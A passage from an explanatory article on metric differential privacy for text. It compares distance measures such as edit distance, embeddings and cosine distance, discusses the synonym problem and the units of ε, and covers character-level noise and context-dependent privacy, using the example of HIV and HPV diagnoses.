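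| Answers close to a reference model | Documents; with or without one marked group | Whole answer | Whether the marked group was there | Unmarked text; the length of the secret |
| Noise in training | Training sets, one record apart; or gradients, by direction | Training run; or unit of gradient distance | The effect of one record | Facts that many records repeat |
| Attribute guessing | Groups of people; largest distance between paired texts | Unit of text distance | Differences between groups that write alike | Groups that many small cues reveal |

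Methods that add noise to words or vectors depend on how their designers measure the distance between two texts. Clipped sampling, reference models and DP-SGD don't need such a measure, because they protect all neighbours equally.

### Two diagnoses and a paraphrase

Suppose a medical note contains one of these sentences:

- The patient has HIV.
- The patient has HPV.
- The patient has human immunodeficiency virus.

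HIV and HPV are different viruses, while "human immunodeficiency virus" is the full name of HIV. To keep a diagnosis secret, a mechanism has to make "HIV" hard to distinguish from "HPV", but it hardly matters whether a reader can tell "HIV" from its full name.

| Distance | From HIV to HPV | From HIV to its full name |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1 | 25 |
| Word vectors, position by position | Distance between the two word vectors | None, because one sentence has four words and the other six |
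| Word mover's distance | One quarter of the distance between the two word vectors | Half of the average distance that the moved weight travels |
| Sentence vectors | Depends on the model | Depends on the model, but should be small |

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one text into the other. Ignoring capitals, HIV is one replacement from HPV and 25 insertions from its own full name. With ε = 1 per edit, an attacker choosing between HIV and HPV is right at most 73% of the time. We want this protection, but the pair gets it only because the two names are spelled alike. Syphilis is six edits from HIV, while "hives", an itchy rash, is only two. In a similar example from Tian and Tandon, "uninformed" is one edit from "uniformed" but far from "uneducated", which is much closer in meaning.

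Distances between word vectors reflect how words are used, not how they are spelled. Besides the straight-line (Euclidean) distance of the noisy-word mechanism, a designer can choose angular distance, which compares only the vectors' directions, or Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to gaps along directions in which the vocabulary's vectors vary more. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a gap of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second.

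None of these distances accounts for which differences are sensitive. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) criticises spherical noise for implicitly assuming that every dimension of an embedding is equally sensitive. Noise based on Mahalanobis distance isn't spherical, because it follows how the vocabulary varies, but a direction in which the vocabulary varies little doesn't necessarily reveal sensitive information such as a diagnosis.

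Word mover's distance gives every word in a text equal weight and measures the least total movement needed to turn one text's set of word vectors into the other's. Xie and colleagues consider it more suitable than generic distances for comparing the meaning of documents. In the four-word sentence about HIV, each word has a weight of one quarter, so changing HIV to HPV moves a quarter of the weight. In the six-word paraphrase, each word has a weight of one sixth, so the three shared words keep half of the weight in place and the other half must move. The paraphrase is therefore closer to the original than the HPV sentence is only if the moved weight travels, on average, less than half the distance from HIV to HPV.

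Changing one word produces a smaller word mover's distance in a longer note. If the vectors for HIV and HPV are 3 apart and ε is 10, the permitted probability ratio is about 1,800 for the four-word sentence. In a note of 100 words, the same change moves only one hundredth of the weight and the ratio is 1.35, so a mechanism would need far more noise to satisfy the guarantee. Word mover's distance also ignores word order, so "Alice infected Bob" and "Bob infected Alice" are at distance zero.

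A sentence-embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so you can compare texts of any length. But these models often miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tested an embedding model called SONAR on a long sentence about research funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the model placed opposite statements closer together than near-identical ones. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of similarity between texts is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

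This flaw partly helps privacy. If "The patient has HIV" and "The patient does not have HIV" have nearby vectors, metric DP makes it hard to tell whether the patient is infected. But the topic stays visible, and a chatbot that receives the noisy version may conclude the opposite about the diagnosis.

### The synonym problem

Designers usually want a distance that follows meaning, so that the noisy text still makes sense. *STAMP* (Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example that "doctor" and "physician" should be harder to distinguish than "doctor" and "banana". But "doctor" and "physician" reveal the same thing about a person's job, so the guarantee is strongest between synonyms, where there is least to hide. Klymenko and colleagues ask how replacing one word with another increases anyone's privacy, and replacing a word with a synonym hardly increases it.

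Suppose HIV is 0.1 from its full name and 1 from HPV under an ideal semantic distance. With ε = 2, an attacker guessing between the abbreviation and the full name is right at most 55% of the time, but one guessing between HIV and HPV may be right up to 88% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.4 reduces that 88% to 60%. But then any given output can be at most 7.4 times as likely for HIV as for a word 5 units away, so the replacement will often make no sense.

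Converting every term to a standard name before adding noise removes the synonyms, so the remaining distances are between different facts. But nearby facts can still reveal the same sensitive information. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, describe a program that replaces the name of a medication with that of a similar drug. The provider can't be sure which drug the user takes, but can still guess the illness. Similarly, if a mechanism hides HIV among HPV and syphilis, a reader can still infer that the patient probably has a sexually transmitted infection.

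A distance designed for secrecy might instead put HIV close to a sprained ankle. This would work for proofreading a letter, where the corrections don't depend on the diagnosis, but it would ruin a question about treatment. Klymenko and colleagues describe a milder version of this conflict. Newer embedding models tend to put words close together if they fit the same context, even if they mean different things. They see this as a problem for preserving meaning, but it helps hide a diagnosis, since HPV fits most sentences that contain HIV.

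### Distances that break the rules

Programmers often turn cosine similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1. As Schubert explains in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021), the result is not a metric, because the distance between two vectors can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance 1 from each other, but each is only about 0.29 from (1, 1).

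| | Direct, from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | By way of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − cosine | 1 | 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.59 |
| Straight line between vectors scaled to length 1 | 1.41 | 0.77 + 0.77 = 1.53 |
| Angle | 90° | 45° + 45° = 90° |

Because of this defect, a mechanism that accepts vectors in every direction can satisfy the metric DP inequality with 1 − cosine as the distance only if it ignores its input. Vectors 1 degree apart are at a distance of only 0.00015, so the 90 steps between two perpendicular vectors add up to 0.014. At ε = 10, applying the inequality to each step limits the ratio of output probabilities for the perpendicular vectors to 1.15, while applying it to the pair directly allows 22,000. Smaller steps bring the total distance as close to zero as we like, which forces the ratio to 1. Any proof that a useful mechanism of this kind satisfies the inequality must therefore contain a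 mistake. A mechanism for a finite vocabulary can satisfy it without ignoring its input, because the steps between its vectors can't be made arbitrarily small.

The angle and the straight-line distance between scaled vectors are both proper metrics. Tian and colleagues list cosine distance as an option for text, but their theorem uses straight-line distance. *Locality Sensitive Hashing with Extended Differential Privacy* (2020) proposes mechanisms for angular distance and gives "cosine distance" as another name for it. Readers need to check the formula, since "cosine distance" may refer to either metric.

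A metric must also be zero only between identical items, but two different texts can have the same embedding. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), which measures how well AI tools remove sensitive concepts, explicitly allows for this. Metric DP is no weaker when the distance is zero, because the mechanism must then treat both texts identically. This hides the difference between them completely but can destroy the meaning, as in the example of who infected whom.

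Word-by-word guarantees, such as those in *1-Diffractor* (2024) and *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024), cover only sentences of equal length, so texts of different lengths need an extra rule. A program could pad every text with blanks to a fixed length and treat a blank as another word. The blank then needs a distance from every word, just as an empty training record needs one from every text. The mechanism must also be able to turn blanks into words and words into blanks, or the output will still reveal the text's length.

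Padding doesn't solve the problem of shifted words that Mattern and colleagues described. Word-level edit distance would count a word added at the start of a note as a single insertion. But a designer can't just substitute it into the definition, because noise added to each position separately won't satisfy the new bound.

### What one unit of ε means

Rescaling an embedding changes the units of ε. Doubling every vector in a table means that ε = 5 in the new table gives the same guarantee as ε = 10 in the old one.

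Many systems scale every vector to length 1, which changes the relative distances as well as the unit. No two vectors can then be more than 2 apart, so the privacy loss for one vector is at most 2ε (*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, 2026). Fu, Ning and Hong (2026), in *Differentially Private GraphRAG*, halve the distance between scaled vectors, which reduces the largest possible loss to ε. With ε = 5, the maximum probability ratio is about 22,000 without the halving and 148 with it.

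*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* compares methods by giving each the same worst-case total privacy loss of 150. For a text of 100 tokens and a maximum distance of 2, ε is 0.75 per token. Using the same total makes the comparison fairer, but the methods may still differ in how well they protect the pair of texts that matters to the user.

Starting from that pair and working back to ε is more informative, as in the location example and as *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) suggests. This works well on a map, where everyone agrees on the distance, but embedding models give different distances for the same texts, as the similarity scores in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction from Narrative Medical Reports* (2025) show. The table uses two of that paper's pairs of opposite findings. The last two rows convert the scores for the diabetes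 pair into distances between scaled vectors and show the ε that would limit the probability ratio to 2.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, evidence or no evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Cosine, history or no history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Distance, diabetes pair | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| ε for a ratio of 2, diabetes pair | 1.16 | 0.74 | 2.83 |

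The same guarantee requires an ε almost four times as large with model C as with model B. If a developer calculated ε with C and then switched to B, the permitted ratio for the diabetes pair would rise from 2 to 14. The two models also give different answers about which pair is closer, so rescaling one model's distances could not make them match the other's.

### A distance for each task

Some researchers think a distance designed for one task can be good enough if its scale is stated. Xie and colleagues argue that domain-specific distances fit the data better and require less damaging noise than local DP. Fu and colleagues say a metric and its scale must be specified together with ε. Their system, RelGuard, protects documents that an AI system turns into a graph of people, organisations and the relations between them. If a document says that Alice works for Company B, RelGuard may replace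 "works for" with another relation that could hold between a person and a company, or delete the link.

A narrow task makes the choice of distance easier. RelGuard compares only relations, using distances from 0 to 1, and picks replacements that suit the types of the two entities. Against the attacks that Fu and colleagues tested, it lowered the attackers' score for recovering relations by 27 to 44% compared with the best earlier defence. The score for answering legitimate questions fell by 3 to 9%.

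But stating the scale doesn't solve the synonym problem. Fu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it recovers a relation with the same meaning, while their guarantee is strongest between relations with similar meanings. They reduce this conflict by converting phrases such as "works at" and "is employed by" to one standard form before adding noise. Their definition also compares one existing relation with another, so it doesn't limit how well an attacker can tell whether Alice had any link to the company, though deleting links may make this harder in practice.

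### Noise in every character

Another approach avoids semantic distance altogether. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, randomise each character of a prompt separately. Their program chooses from 94 printable characters and leaves the spaces alone. It keeps a character with probability

e^ε / (93 + e^ε)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 at random. The provider's language model then corrects the text as if it were full of typing errors, and carries out the user's request.

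For two words of equal length, the program satisfies metric DP with Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their characters differ. HIV and HPV differ at one position. At ε = 5.5, the program keeps each character 72% of the time, and an attacker choosing between HIV and HPV from the noisy letters alone is right about 86% of the time. Replacing "HIV" with its full name changes the word lengths, so no finite ε covers that paraphrase.

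The method relies on sensitive words being rare. A model can turn "cbrr/MpondenXe" back into "correspondence", but it can't recover an unfamiliar surname once several letters have changed. The program therefore doesn't need a tagger to find the sensitive words. The table shows how many words GPT-4o mini restored in hospital records.

| ε per character | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
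| Sensitive words restored | 0.01% | 0.6% | 6% | 18% | 34% | 74% |
| Other words restored | 5% | 18% | 43% | 70% | 83% | 92% |

The gap between the two rows is large at ε = 5 and 5.5, and asking the model to correct the text a second time barely changed the results. But the sensitive words in this test were identifiers such as names, locations, phone numbers and record numbers. Diagnoses were counted with the other words, and the model restored 70% of those at ε = 5.5. "Pregnant", "divorce" and "HIV" are common words that fit familiar contexts, so the method is likely to protect them poorly. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that they can't provide privacy for every use, and they consider weaker protection for common words desirable because it keeps the prompt useful.

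### Noise where it matters

Tian and colleagues try to put the noise where it matters. STAMP sorts words by whether they are sensitive and whether the task needs them, then gives each group its own ε:

| | Important to the task | Unimportant to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 parts | 1 part |
| Not sensitive | 4 parts | 3 parts |

A name in a customer's complaint may be sensitive but irrelevant to the answer, so it gets the smallest ε and the most noise. A word's importance depends on the question, which is a good reason to avoid one fixed setting for all words. "Einstein" matters if someone asks who developed the theory of relativity, but not if they ask when the Nobel Prize began. In the three sentences, the diagnosis would get 1 part for proofreading and 2 parts for a question about treatment.

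However, the guarantee depends on how words are selected. STAMP's theorem compares only texts whose words belong to the same groups in the same order, and it assumes that the assignment of words to groups is public. A fixed word list meets this condition. STAMP also suggests using entity recognisers and attention scores, but their results can depend on the surrounding private text. When they do, the theorem doesn't cover some comparisons, as with the uneven budgets for rewriting.

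### Sensitivity that depends on context

Critics of fixed distances argue that the words alone don't determine what is private. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later texts Charlie the news. All three messages concern the same secret, though Bob's question never mentions a divorce and his message to Charlie isn't part of Alice's data. A phone number may likewise be harmless when it belongs to a company and sensitive when it belongs to a private person, but a fixed distance between two phone numbers is the same in both cases.

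Brown and colleagues conclude that differential privacy needs a secret to have clear boundaries, which secrets in natural language rarely have. Protecting a single sentence doesn't hide a secret that appears in other sentences, and protecting everything one person wrote doesn't hide it in other people's messages. Group privacy doesn't help much when many people share a secret. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, for over a year before publication. Even with ε = 0.1 for each person, the bound for 300 people is ε = 30, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 10 trillion.

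Defenders can reply that differential privacy guarantees only a limit on the effect of the protected unit, which is still valuable. Brown and colleagues largely agree. They say differential privacy works when a secret stays within one person's text, as with a search history, and that training with it is better for an individual than training without it. They object to calling this limited protection "privacy" without qualification, and they recommend training language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public.

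Ganesh and colleagues apply the argument to prompts. If the protected unit is a whole conversation, the noise makes the answer useless, but if it is a single word, the rest of the prompt can reveal the secret. Measuring similarity between embeddings doesn't solve this, because closeness in vector space may not match closeness in meaning. A cautious designer must therefore add extra noise. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on prompt privacy and found that more than three quarters proposed methods for all uses of language models. None of the 11 public tools they examined was designed for a particular context or used differential privacy.

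They also consider the objection that an imperfect general tool is better than none, since people who face too many choices may not protect themselves at all. They reply that such a tool can create a false sense of security and lead people to share more than they otherwise would. They instead recommend testing tools in specific contexts and putting uses with different privacy needs in separate applications, such as ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare.

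This advice is compatible with metric DP, since a separate medical service could have its own distance. The problem is harder in a general chatbot. Someone might ask it to proofread a letter that mentions HIV, then ask which drugs treat the infection. HIV and HPV should be close for the first request and far apart for the second. A program could switch distances between requests, but the privacy losses add up if the same provider sees both. An accurate question about treatment would reveal the diagnosis that the noise in the letter had hidden.
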